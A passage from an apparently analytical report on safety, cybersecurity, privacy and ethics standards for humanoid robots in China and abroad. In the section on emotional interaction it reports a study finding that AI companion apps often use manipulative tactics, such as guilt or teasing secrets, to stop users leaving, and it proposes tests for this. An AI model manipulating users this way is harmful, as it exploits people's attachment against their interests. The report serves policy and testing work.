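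Some of the 20 dangerous failures may injure no one. For example, if a robot's person-detection function fails at night in an empty warehouse, a self-test may find the fault before anyone arrives. But the performance level applies to each safety function separately, so the fleet could have up to 100 dangerous failures a year if each robot has five level d functions.

Engineers rarely establish such low rates by waiting for failures. They calculate them from the design and from data on its parts. Ding and colleagues list the inputs:

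- **Category** describes the structure of the safety function, including whether a second channel can take over if the first fails.
- **Mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D)** covers one channel and ignores harmless failures.
- **Diagnostic coverage** is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself.
- **Common-cause failure** measures account for the chance that one event disables both channels, such as overheating in a shared cabinet.

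Take a contactor, the switch that cuts the power to a motor. Its maker runs a sample of contactors and finds the number of operations by which 10% have failed, known as B10. Suppose that number is 1 million and half of the failures are dangerous, because the switch sticks closed. It would then take about 2 million operations for 10% to fail dangerously. For a contactor that switches 20,000 times a year, the standard formula gives

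MTTF_D = 2,000,000 / (0.1 × 20,000) = 1,000 years.

This figure comes from the wear of many identical switches, so nobody has to test a contactor for 1,000 years. It remains useful as long as the factory keeps making the switches the same way. A fleet of 10,000 robots would have about one dangerous failure every seven years at the PFH_D of Siemens's conventional emergency-stop chain.

### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

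A learned controller is software, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Many humanoids use one to walk, handle objects or plan. A neural network has no contacts that wear out, so nobody can measure its B10.

The AI controller's errors are systematic. If a network misclassifies a crouching child as a box in a certain light, it will tend to repeat the error whenever those conditions recur, and so will every robot with the same software. The failure rate depends on how often the robot meets those conditions, so no single rate describes the controller, which could be nearly faultless in a warehouse and dangerous in a nursery.

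A second channel works well against random faults, because two sensors seldom break at the same moment and a safety controller can detect when their readings differ. It helps much less against a neural network's errors, because two copies of one network that receive the same image will normally make the same error. A second network with a different design and different training data would provide better protection, although both might still perform poorly on the same unusual scene.

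Ordinary software also has systematic errors, which machinery standards address by controlling how engineers specify, write, review and test the code. An engineer can read a rule that stops an arm when a gate opens and check it against the specification. But a neural network with millions of numerical weights has no line of code for recognizing a child, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a child looks like.

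If a system runs for *T* hours in conditions that represent real use without a dangerous failure, its maker can be 95% confident that its dangerous failure rate is below about 3/*T* an hour. To show by testing alone that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ an hour, the upper limit of level d, the maker would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours.

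By then the maker would have changed the software many times. Strictly, each update produces a new controller, and the old test hours don't count for it. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, could collect 3 million hours in under two months, but the robots would be working among the people the test was meant to protect, and a monthly update would still interrupt the test.

This may be too strict for small updates. If a robot has separate controllers for walking and folding towels, a change to how it folds shouldn't require repeating all its walking tests. But if one large network does both, retraining it on towels can also change the robot's other behaviour, and the maker has to test for that. Freezing the software of a certified model would keep its test results valid but delay improvements, including safety improvements.

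Yu Xiuming, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, lists loss of control during autonomous operation among the hazards of humanoids. He also says the parties' responsibilities for algorithm upgrades are unclear, 郭倩 reports.

Two of MIIT's November standards relate to how makers develop learned controllers. As 中金在线 describes them, SJ/T 12354-2026 covers training data from collection and labelling to use and destruction, including tracing its origin, and SJ/T 12353-2026 covers training grounds, where makers collect data, train models and check them first in simulation and then on real robots. Good records could help a maker find out why a robot mistook a child for a box and correct the data, but the maker cannot use them to prove that no similar mistake remains.

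A robot may be safer with a controller that nobody can certify than with a certifiable one. If a learned controller recovers from a push that would topple a robot running conventional software, banning it could lead to more falls. But a regulator would find it difficult to distinguish this controller from one that only does well in demonstrations.

### A certified safety layer

Engineers usually respond by keeping the learned controller out of the safety function. A second, much simpler controller sits between the network and the motors:

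1. The network proposes a movement, such as reaching towards a table at 1 m/s.
2. The safety layer checks the proposal against fixed limits on speed, force, position and distance from people.
3. If the movement is within the limits, the layer passes it to the motors.
4. If not, the layer slows the movement, blocks it or brings the robot to a safe state.

The safety layer can be short enough for engineers to review in full, and it can run on certified two-channel hardware, so they can calculate its performance level in the normal way. The maker can also improve the network without repeating the whole assessment, as long as the safety layer's assumptions still hold.

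The Siemens test cell had a version of this arrangement outside the robot, with a certified light curtain and safety controller. Ding and colleagues also gave the robot a laser sensor that let it stop for obstacles, but they excluded that function from their safety case because nobody had established its performance level or its independence from other systems.

On a walking humanoid, the layer cannot cut the power as a last resort, so it still depends on uncertified balancing software. A maker could add a simple backup controller that only stops and balances the robot, and try to certify that instead. The maker would still have to show that the backup can take over from any posture the learned controller might leave the robot in.

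The layer also protects only against dangers it can measure. A robot that slowly and gently hands a toddler a bottle of bleach stays within its speed and force limits. To prevent this, the layer would have to detect the toddler and the bleach, which probably requires another neural network and so brings back the original problem.

The maker also cannot ignore the quality of the learned controller. Suppose the safety layer misses one unsafe command in 100,000. If the controller issues one unsafe command every 1,000 hours, one gets through every 100 million hours. If an update makes the controller issue ten an hour, one gets through every 10,000 hours, even though the safety layer is unchanged. A certificate for the safety layer should therefore state the maximum rate at which it may have to intervene, and the maker should monitor whether the robots stay within that limit.

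A safety layer is still the most practical approach for arms, hands and wheeled bases, where simple limits cover the main physical hazards and cutting the power can make the machine safe. It covers less of the risk for legs.

### International guidance and China's draft on trustworthiness

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements.

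One of the two ways TR 5469 classifies an application is by how much safety depends on the AI. At usage level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by making the safety layer intervene more often. At level D, engineers have separated the AI well enough that it has no effect on the safety function.

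The other classification concerns the technology. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can make up the difference. For Class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

The two scales help separate the parts of a humanoid. A network that chooses which towel to fold, behind a strict safety layer, would probably be at level C. A learned balancing controller is closer to A1 if the robot relies on it to stop safely. Both might use similar neural networks, but the balancing controller needs much stronger evidence.

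A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further by setting requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. It is unconfirmed whether ISO and IEC have published it. Requirements for assessing AI would help makers, but they could not by themselves provide the missing failure data for a particular balancing controller.

China's closest equivalent is the draft *General requirements of trustworthiness for embodied intelligence* (project 20255545-Z-469), which SESEC listed as being drafted in early 2026. As a guidance document, it would not bind makers, despite the word "requirements" in its title. The responsible Chinese subcommittee is the national counterpart of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI that helped write TR 5469, which should make it easier to bring the international approach into the Chinese text.

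Trustworthiness is broader than functional safety. It normally includes security, privacy and transparency as well as reliability, and a robot could do well on most of these but still lack a safe way to stop. The Chinese guidance would be most useful for physical safety if, like TR 5469, it distinguished AI that a safety function depends on from other AI. It is unconfirmed whether the drafters plan to do this.

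### Differences between robots of the same model

Ratings and test results apply to a customer's robot only if it is like the ones the laboratory examined. *Global Times* reported that many specialists at the February standards meeting said makers still struggle to produce robots this consistently. Chen Jianyu of Robotera said a humanoid depends on a long chain of suppliers, components, assembly, operating systems and algorithms, and small variations at any stage can affect the result.

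In his example of the badly glued motors, the faulty robots presumably had the same design and software as the others, so a design review would not have revealed the fault. A simulation would not have revealed it either, unless someone had thought to model the badly applied glue.

A test of one sample would probably have missed it as well. If 5% of a large production run has such a fault, a laboratory that tests one robot has a 5% chance of choosing a faulty one. It would need to test 59 robots, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including at least one faulty robot. Checking how every robot walks before it leaves the factory would be more practical, at least for faults that are visible by then.

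Poor assembly can also undermine a performance level. Ding and colleagues describe a conservative assumption that 10% of failures affect both channels of a redundant system. If one channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, both would fail together about once in a million hours, which is the upper limit of the failure rate for level d. If the same worker glued the sensors badly in both channels, the true share could be far higher, and the second channel would provide much less protection than the calculation assumes.

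Learned controllers may make these differences matter more. A maker normally trains one controller for all robots of the same model and varies the simulated motors during training, so that the controller can cope with small differences between robots. A loose motor may fall outside the range simulated in training. The maker could widen the range, but every robot might then walk more cautiously.

SJ/T 12356-2026, the November standard on powered joints, provides common performance measures and test methods for torso and leg joints, which could help makers catch faulty parts earlier. The standard is voluntary, and its benefit will depend on whether makers test each batch or only a supplier's first samples.

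Chen advised improving products quickly and keeping a record of past mistakes, like a student's notebook of wrong answers. This suits faults that makers have already seen. To find faults that appear only after long use, makers would have to keep some robots well ahead of customers' oldest ones in total use, and re-examine robots that have already worked for years.

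## Data protection and cybersecurity

A humanoid's speed limits, person detection and stop commands depend on software, so they protect people only if nobody tampers with it. An intruder can take control of a robot strong enough to injure someone. The sensors that keep the robot from walking into people also record them, and the recordings can expose their private lives.

China's personal information law already applies to the recordings, and a voluntary standard covers the security of service robots. The mandatory ethics standard proposed in December would add privacy rules for humanoids, but MIIT has not published a draft.

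### What a humanoid records

A household humanoid may record the layout of the rooms, the family's possessions and conversations, and signs of their health, religion and relationships. In a factory, it can record workers' faces, voices and movements, and in a shopping centre it records passers-by, including children. These examples come from *隐私保护的重塑* (2026), a guide for robot companies by 陈文昊, 原舒仪 and 李诗, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

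Recordings that seem harmless separately can reveal a lot together. A month of kitchen images, for example, shows when the family is out. A robot with a capable AI model can also infer things nobody told it, such as an illness from a pill box and a few missed meals. Zhang, Jia and colleagues call this risk inferential privacy in *Human-Robot Interaction Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls to Dynamic Learning*.

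陈文昊 and colleagues advise companies to distinguish between the data a sensor can capture, the data the task needs, the data that must leave the robot and the data that must be stored long term. To avoid a chair, a robot needs the chair's position only briefly, and it can calculate that on board without uploading a clear picture of the person sitting there. To pick up a cup, it needs the cup's outline and coordinates, not a picture of the whole room.

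Robot makers have a strong reason to keep data that isn't needed for the current task, because it may be valuable for training later models. Developers of embodied AI largely assume that their models will improve as they collect more data, according to *具身智能训练场研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute.

### How personal information law already applies

The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about identifiable people, whatever device collects it. A company needs a legal basis for using the information, such as consent or a contract that requires it. It must also collect only what it needs for its purpose and keep the data no longer than necessary. For serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

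Stricter rules apply to sensitive personal information, which includes biometric and health data, location tracks and any personal information about children under 14. A company normally needs separate consent to use it, and a parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14. Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes into Effect November 1* (2025) describes a voluntary standard, GB/T 45574-2025, that sets more detailed operating requirements for applying these rules.

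A video of someone's face is not automatically biometric data. 陈文昊 and colleagues distinguish between recording a face incidentally, detecting a person, telling people apart and establishing who someone is. The stricter rules for biometric data usually apply once a company extracts facial features to identify or track people. A robot that stops for any human shape therefore needs much less sensitive data than one that greets each family member by name.

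The law does not apply to people handling information for their own family affairs, so the owner of a household robot is generally exempt, but the maker that receives the recordings is not. When several companies are involved, the Han Kun lawyers assign responsibility to whoever decides how to use the data, as they explain in *生态治理* (2026), a later article in the same series. A cloud company that only stores recordings on a customer's instructions is acting for that customer, but a model company that uses the same recordings to train its own general model may itself be responsible for that training.

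Consent is a weak safeguard for some of the people a robot records. A factory can rely on lawful workplace rules instead of consent where processing workers' data is necessary for managing staff, so workers may have little say. In public places, the law allows cameras only where they are needed for public security, and it requires clear signs. Lawmakers wrote that rule for installed equipment, and it is unclear how it applies to a robot that walks through a shopping centre using its cameras to avoid people.

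This law regulates what companies do with information, and regulators usually act after a company has misused it. The proposed mandatory ethics standard would instead regulate the product, so a robot with no working deletion function could be illegal to sell even if nobody had misused a recording.

### One household recording under the proposed rules

Suppose an 80-year-old woman has a humanoid robot at home that her daughter bought. The robot is helping her sort her pills when a neighbour visits with his five-year-old son, and it records two minutes of video and sound. 周 and 张 report five data clauses in the proposal that would affect this recording.

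| Stage | Proposed clause | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Before recording | Informed consent | Whose consent counts, and whether the robot must still work if someone refuses |
| In a private setting | Automatic protection | Which settings are private, and what the robot must do there |
| Storage | Encryption of biometric data | Who holds the keys, and whether the clause covers ordinary video |
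| Retention | Deletion within a time limit | The length of the limit, when it starts and which copies it covers |
| Scrapping | Irreversible destruction of the robot's data | The method, who carries it out and how anyone checks |

**Consent.** The daughter accepted the privacy policy in an app, but she is not in the kitchen. Her mother may never have seen the policy, the neighbour certainly hasn't, and the boy is too young to consent for himself. 陈文昊 and colleagues recommend giving notice in several ways, including a light on the robot, spoken prompts and a visitor mode. The neighbour can see from the light that the robot is recording, but he has no practical way to refuse except to leave.

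Even owners may have limited choice over data collection. At a June 2026 meeting on a voluntary association standard for robot users' privacy, the media scholar 支庭荣 called for a ban on terms that make a product unusable unless the customer authorizes data collection, according to 财经网's *中国首个机器人用户隐私保护团体标准正式立项* (2026). A humanoid can't walk safely with its cameras off, so such a ban would work only if users could let the robot use its cameras but refuse to have the data uploaded or used for training.

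Suppose a robot follows a woman into the bathroom to steady her. Switching off its cameras would be the simplest way to protect her privacy, but the robot could then no longer see her slip or see where to put its own feet. A better rule would let it use the images to move safely but not save or send them. The rule would also need to cover more than certain rooms, because a conversation about pills in the kitchen may be more sensitive than anything in an empty bathroom.

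If the robot recognizes the woman by her face, it stores a numerical template of her features. The encryption clause would clearly cover that template, but it might not cover the video of her pill labels. Encryption protects her if a thief steals the robot's memory, but not if the thief also gets the key or if an employee with access misuses the recording.

**Retention.** Copies of the two minutes of footage may by now be on the robot, on a cloud server, in a backup and with a contractor who labels videos. 陈文昊 and colleagues warn that companies often delete an original but keep copies or searchable extracts. A 30-day limit would achieve little if it applied only to the copy on the robot. Drafters would also need an exception for accident records, or a maker could lawfully delete the evidence before anyone investigated.

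**Scrapping.** The daughter scraps the robot after six years. A specialist can often recover data after ordinary deletion, so "irreversible" would have to mean something stronger, such as physically destroying the memory or destroying the only key to encrypted data. As reported, the clause covers data in the scrapped machine. It would not necessarily cover cloud copies, and selling the robot second-hand would not count as scrapping it.

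The five clauses lack an important protection, a limit on what data the robot may collect. Such a limit would reduce the damage if encryption failed, because data that a robot never stores can't leak. The science ministry's November guidelines do include one. 刘垠, in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (2026), quotes Li Tao of Nankai University, who says the limit responds to robots' continuous sensing and restricts collection to the minimum that a function needs. However, 谷业凯 reports in *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026) that the guidelines are only for researchers' reference. The ethics standard may still contain a similar limit, since the list that 周 and 张 give is not complete.

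### Recordings as training data

A company could also use the woman's recording to train a robot to sort pills. Han Kun's lawyers treat this as a separate purpose from helping her, and say that a ticked box about product improvement usually does not justify it. They recommend letting users choose separately whether to allow image uploads, speech analysis and training on their interactions. Since July 2026, other rules, for services that offer continuing emotional interaction, have required companies to get separate consent before training a model on sensitive interaction data.

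A recording is hardest to delete after a model has been trained on it, because erasing the video does not undo its effect on the model's numerical weights, and there is no simple way to remove that effect. 陈文昊 and colleagues list retraining, editing the model and blocking certain outputs as possible responses. Where deletion is technically hard, the law requires a company to stop all processing except storage and security measures. It is unclear how this applies to a model already running in thousands of robots, since each use of the model arguably still uses what it learned from the recording.

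Several standards besides the November one, SJ/T 12354-2026, deal with training data, mostly its quality and management. SESEC lists guidance being drafted on the quality of embodied AI data and on data training grounds, and an industry standard on data collection that was awaiting approval in early 2026. Committee representatives told SESEC that the February system also covers data throughout its life cycle, but the system places this under brain-like intelligence instead of safety and ethics.

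China has stricter standards for generative AI. 周睿康 and colleagues describe GB/T 45652-2025, which covers the lawful origin of training data and the protection of personal information in it. A companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, recommends procedures for keeping personal information out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET doubts that the companion standard's stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. Both standards were designed for services that generate content, so a robot maker could argue that they do not cover a model that only moves a robot's arms.

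The nearest international equivalent, ISO 26264-1 on humanoid robot datasets, is at an early stage. Work on it began in January 2026, according to *Humanoid robot datasets*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The planned standard would cover datasets from planning to decommissioning and include security and privacy requirements.

### When an intruder controls the robot

*治理框架新范式* (2026), the first article in the Han Kun lawyers' series, describes a robot's data as a loop. Sensors record the surroundings, software on the robot and in the cloud interprets the recording, the robot acts, and its action changes what the sensors record next. A fault in access rights can therefore let a stranger both watch through the robot's cameras and move the robot.

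An intruder could make a humanoid unsafe at normal walking speed by removing the 0.5 m/s limit near people. A 35 kg humanoid could then walk into an adult's chest at 1 m/s, a speed that the October standards expect it to reach. Under the ISO collision model, the force would be about 550 newtons, roughly twice the limit for a brief impact.

Reliability figures do not cover the danger of a deliberate attack. Random failures happen at different times and places, but an intruder who gained access to the computer that manages a fleet could affect every robot at once, and would probably do so when it would do the most harm.

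Such weaknesses exist in real products. In August 2025, a security researcher disclosed a flaw in the management platform of Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company whose delivery robots work in restaurants, hotels and hospitals. It could have let someone with an account redirect robots that were not theirs, according to VicOne's *From Perception to Action*, and Pudu has since fixed it. (VicOne sells security products for robots, so it has an interest in the subject.)

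陈文昊 and colleagues advise makers to link their response to a data breach with the robot's safety functions, so that suspicious commands put the robot into a safe state. Cutting the power alone is not enough to make a walking humanoid safe. The stop command also needs protection, because an intruder who triggers it at a bad moment can make the robot fall or hit something. Yet a bystander must be able to stop the robot without a password. A sensible design would let anyone press the physical stop button and require strong authentication for remote stops.

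### The cybersecurity committee's report

The March 2026 report by 周睿康 and colleagues for TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, examines these problems in factories. It divides the security of industrial embodied AI into four kinds:

- **Physical security** means preventing collisions, crushing and falls through measures such as force limits, barriers and emergency stops.
- **Cybersecurity** protects data and commands on their way between sensors, software and motors, so that nobody can steal, change or forge them.
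- **Control security** is the ability to keep performing a task correctly despite disturbances, worn parts or attacks.
- **Cognitive security** means that the AI's perception and decisions remain trustworthy, even if someone corrupts its training data or shows it misleading images.

The division is useful because an attack can succeed in one of these areas while the others still work. If someone alters what a robot's cameras appear to show, its encrypted network will still deliver the wrong decision and its motors will carry it out. TC260's four kinds differ from the layers that Liang Liang described for the February system in that they separate control from cognition and include no ethical layer, which suits a factory better than a home.

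周睿康 and colleagues also discuss faults and attacks that occur together. A worn gear changes a robot's vibration readings, which should alert the maintenance system. An attacker who made the readings look normal could let the gear fail without damaging anything themselves. Safety engineers usually plan for random faults and security engineers for intruders, so neither group may test this case. The report also treats workers' privacy as a security matter, because criminals who obtained recordings of how people work could use them to plan more convincing deceptions.

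The report found no complete set of standards dedicated to industrial embodied AI, in China or abroad. It proposes eight:

| Subject | Proposed standards |
|---|---|
| Network | Basic cybersecurity protection |
| Data | Classification and grading; security management |
| AI | Algorithm security; model security |
| People and robots | Interaction security |
| Evaluation | Indicators of trustworthiness; assessment of algorithm security |

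周睿康 and colleagues want the network and data standards to form the core of the system. Starting with these would leave the newest risks until later, but it is practical because engineers already know how to test a login or an encrypted connection and know much less about testing an AI model's judgement.

The report is non-binding research. Its risk analysis is more convincing than its survey of foreign standards, which attributes detailed encryption rules for force-sensor data to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a document that contains no requirements.

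### Security requirements for service robots

GB/T 45502-2025, a voluntary national standard in force since October 2025, already covers many humanoids outside factories. VicOne summarizes its scope as personal, household and public-service robots. The standard applies to the robot, the terminal that operates it and the system that manages it remotely, so it would cover a platform like Pudu's.

The controls include checking users' identities and permissions, encrypting data and keeping logs. The robot must also check that a software update is genuine and undamaged, and return to the previous version if the update fails. Without this fallback, an interrupted update to a humanoid's balancing software could leave the robot unable to stand.

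An annex describes five levels of protection. Level 1 covers basic control over connections and sensitive data, level 3 adds protection against forged or repeated commands, and level 5 covers attacks on the robot's perception, decisions and movements. The levels are for information only, so a maker can follow the standard without reaching level 5, although a humanoid that lifts people out of bed seems to need it.

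A humanoid in a factory falls outside this scope. TC260's report lists a separate standard for the control units of industrial robots, GB/T 39404-2020, which is under revision. Educational robots have their own information security requirements in GB/T 33265-2025, in force since May 2026 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Safety requirements and testing methods for educational robots*, 2025, contents list). The same model of humanoid could therefore have to meet different security requirements in a factory, a classroom and a home.

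Wang Bing, a vice-president of the China Technology Market Association, told the June meeting that existing national standards do not cover robots' recognition of emotions, 财经网 reports. The association's planned privacy standard is meant to cover it, with special protection for children and older users, but the standard will be voluntary.

### International and European requirements

Foreign rules matter to the many Chinese makers that export. China exported robots worth US$1.74 billion in 2025, 52% more than the year before, according to *出口商品技术指南* (2026), an export guide from the commerce ministry.

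| Document | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots, where an attack could affect safety | Voluntary |
| IEC 62443 | Industrial control systems and the companies that supply and run them | Voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Binding |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, but only where they concern robot safety. A manufacturer has to consider an intruder who changes a speed limit, but not one who only watches workers through the camera. The requirements also do not apply to humanoids in homes, which are outside the scope of Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). GB/T 45502 covers home humanoids, and it addresses data theft as well as the robot's movements.

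IEC 62443 is a series of cybersecurity standards for factories, power stations and similar sites. An engineer divides a system into zones, controls the connections between them and sets a security level for each zone. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 4 protects against skilled, highly motivated attackers with large resources. On a humanoid, the balancing and stopping functions could form a zone with a high security level, separate from the software that uploads video, so that an attacker who broke into the video software would not gain access to the legs.

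The IEC 62443 levels describe the attacker, while the five Chinese levels, according to VicOne's summary, mainly describe the protections. The IEC levels make it easier for a buyer to ask who could break into a robot, while the Chinese levels give a small maker a clearer list of what to build. The top Chinese level also covers attacks on a robot's perception, which IEC 62443 was not specifically designed to address.

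The Cyber Resilience Act goes further than any of these standards because makers cannot sell a covered product in the EU without meeting it. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to design products securely and fix vulnerabilities, and it covers their own cloud services if the product needs them to work. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, so a Chinese maker may have to meet binding security rules for its humanoids in Europe before China has any written specifically for humanoids.

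The Act also requires makers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless they expect the product to be in use for less time. If humanoid models go out of date as quickly as Zhao Tongyang of EngineAI expects, a maker might have to supply security updates for several generations of robots that it no longer sells. VicOne's account of GB/T 45502 mentions checks on updates but no minimum period for supplying them, and the reported clauses of the ethics standard don't mention one either. A humanoid in China could therefore still work well years after its maker has stopped fixing its software.

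## Ethics and emotional interaction

A humanoid that is secure, reliable and gentle can still harm its user, for example by persuading a lonely man to stay at home with it instead of meeting his friends. The mandatory ethics standard that MIIT proposed in December 2026 is partly about this kind of harm. 周 and 张 list five rules on interaction. A humanoid would have to keep telling people that it is a robot, limit "excessive" emotional companionship, get the user's confirmation before intimate touch and have a one-key switch that turns off its emotional mode. It would also be forbidden to induce emotional dependence. MIIT has not published a definition or a test for any of these requirements.

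Robots that raise such questions are already on the market. According to *China Is Trying to Stop People From Falling in Love With Robots* (Prada, 2026), UBTech unveiled a US$137,000 humanoid in 2026 with silicone skin and more than 20 emotional states. UBTech is also helping to draft the ethics standard, along with Unitree and AgiBot, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). Stan adds that one of the nine humanoid standards in the December package covers sensitive personal data, so some privacy duties may end up in that standard.

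### Notice that it is a robot

The notice rule protects people from mistaking the machine for a person. Someone with dementia might take a soft-skinned humanoid for a nurse and trust its advice as they would a nurse's. Gao Xuesong, a researcher quoted by 刘垠, says people can decide how to deal with a robot only once they know it is one.

Press reports differ on how long the notice must last. Prada describes a reminder at startup, while Stan writes that robots would have to identify themselves for as long as they are switched on. The Chinese summary includes the word for "continuously", which supports Stan's account. A reminder given only at startup would miss anyone who arrives later.

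A maker could identify the robot with a permanent mark or a light on its chest. An announcement every ten minutes would add up to 72 in a 12-hour day, and the user would soon stop listening. But a blind person cannot see a light, so the robot should also introduce itself aloud to anyone new.

A tester could check the rule by showing the robot to people of different ages and eyesight, at several distances and in poor light, and asking them what they think it is. The tester should also ask the robot whether it is human, in many wordings, including after a user has told it to play her late husband.

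The notice telling users that they are dealing with a robot could mislead them when a remote operator takes over for a difficult task. A user may undress in front of the robot, unaware that a stranger is watching through its cameras. A second signal showing that a human is operating the robot would solve this, but none of the reported clauses mentions one.

### Confirmation before intimate touch

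A touch well within the force limits can still frighten or humiliate someone, so the proposed rule requires the user to confirm intimate contact first. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) describes "active user consent", so silence would presumably not be enough. Prada writes at one point that buyers would need the robot's consent, but the rule requires the user's.

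A care robot could say what it is about to do, wait for a clear yes and stop if the user objects. A tester could vary the spoken response, trying a yes, a no, silence, a mumble and a yes from the television. The hardest test is when the user changes their mind partway through. For example, a robot lifting a woman out of bed has to lower her before releasing her, or she will fall.

A robot that asks for spoken confirmation six times a day asks 2,190 times a year, and if its speech recognition is 99% accurate, it misunderstands about 22 of the answers. Some of those errors deny the user help she wanted, and others lead the robot to touch her after she refused. The pass mark should be far stricter for unwanted touches than for help wrongly withheld.

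The drafters also have to decide what "intimate" covers. An embrace clearly counts, but washing, dressing and holding a hand are less certain. If the rule covers all body care, a patient may have to confirm so often that she says yes without listening. It would be easier for her to approve a list of tasks in advance and be able to withdraw permission at any time, but the drafters would still have to decide who confirms for a person with severe dementia. The rule as reported also mentions only the user, although a robot might hug someone else, such as a visiting child.

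### The one-key switch

The switch lets people turn off a robot's displays of affection and keep its practical help. A man may be glad a humanoid brings his medicine but dislike it calling him "darling", or his doctor may think he is becoming too attached to it. Without a separate switch, he could stop the endearments only by turning off the whole robot.

Simulated facial expressions are simple to turn off, but warm language is harder to turn off in a robot that talks through a large language model, because the same model produces both medication reminders and endearments. An off switch would have to change the model's instructions or hand the conversation to a model that speaks more plainly, and some emotional language might remain either way.

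A laboratory could make the same few hundred remarks to the robot with the emotional mode on and off, such as "I had a terrible day". Raters who do not know the setting would then judge the replies. The tester should also check that:

- the setting survives a restart and a software update
- balance, person detection and emergency calls still work
- the robot does not plead with the user to change his mind
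- it still responds properly if he says that he wants to die

An abrupt end to a relationship can hurt too. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. Under the science ministry's November guidelines, which 温竞华 (2026) summarizes in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, users should have a way to end a relationship as well as a way to leave a conversation. A humanoid could let users reduce interaction gradually, in addition to offering the instant switch.

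It is also unclear who may turn the robot off. For example, a daughter who paid for her mother's companion robot could turn it off against her mother's wishes.

### Excessive companionship and induced dependence

Time is a poor measure of "excessive" companionship, although it is the easiest one to use. Suppose a robot suggests a break after two hours of continuous conversation. A woman who talks to it for an hour and fifty minutes five times a day would never get the reminder, despite spending over nine hours with it, while a widower who talks for two hours and ten minutes each evening would get it every day. The widower may still see his friends every afternoon, so the time he spends with the robot is also weak evidence of harm.

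A robot could instead look for signs of dependence, such as distress when it has to recharge or a drop in visits and phone calls, but it would wrongly flag many people. If 3% of users are dependent, and the robot detects 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else, it would flag 27 dependent users and 97 others out of every 1,000. Nearly four in five of the people whose companionship it restricts would not be dependent. The robot would also have to monitor its owner's social life, which conflicts with the aim of collecting less data.

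The ban on inducing dependence is more promising because a tester can examine what the robot does instead of diagnosing the user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret to keep them talking. In experiments, these replies kept people in the conversation longer, sometimes out of curiosity or anger rather than pleasure.

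A laboratory could run the same test on a humanoid. If a robot makes no attempt to keep the user from leaving in 200 varied goodbyes, the tester can be 95% confident that it makes such attempts less than about 1.5% of the time. The test should also check for physical tactics that an app cannot use, such as standing in the doorway or reaching for the user's hand.

A test on a new robot could miss behaviour that develops later. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a report from Fudan University, 杨庆峰 and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of risk builds up through repeated interaction rather than occurring as a single event. A robot that remembers months of private conversations has more personal information to draw on than a new one. Testers could give the robot an invented conversation history before testing how it responds when they say goodbye.

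Auditors could also check training records to see how the maker trained the model. Under the science ministry's guidelines, developers should not optimize for longer use or stronger attachment. This is a good rule, but it does not cover every route to the same result. Training a model on users' ratings may make it more flattering if users rate flattery highly, even if nobody set attachment as a goal.

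Most of the terms in the five rules need a definition before a laboratory can test them. The table gives some options.

| Term | Possible measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Continuously" telling people | A mark visible from all sides, plus speech on meeting someone new | People may stop noticing it |
| "Intimate" touch | A list of body areas and actions | The same touch can be care or affection |
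| "Emotional mode" | A list of functions that the switch must turn off | Warmth in ordinary speech is hard to list |
| "Excessive" companionship | Hours of use, or lost contact with other people | Hours do not measure harm; lost contact may have other causes |
| "Inducing" | The share of goodbyes that the robot resists | Covers only one kind of pressure |
| "Emotional dependence" | Change in a questionnaire score over several months | Slow, and needs a comparison group |

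### Algorithms, fairness and social impact

周 and 张 name algorithms and social fairness among the subjects of the ethics standard but report no clauses on either. An obvious fairness test would check whether a robot works equally well for different people. Suppose a humanoid understands 98% of spoken commands in standard Mandarin but 85% in a regional dialect. At 40 commands a day, the Mandarin speaker would have to repeat herself less than once a day on average, and the dialect speaker six times. Misunderstanding "stop" could also put the user in physical danger. Testers could report results separately for each group, including wheelchair users and children, and set a minimum for the worst-served group, since an average over all users would hide the differences.

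Fairness may also mean fair access to robots. Li Tao of Nankai University, one of the experts 刘垠 interviewed, says the guidelines' principle of inclusion addresses the concern that differences in robots' cost and ability could deepen existing inequality. Laboratory tests cannot assess this risk because it depends on prices, subsidies and who gets a robot.

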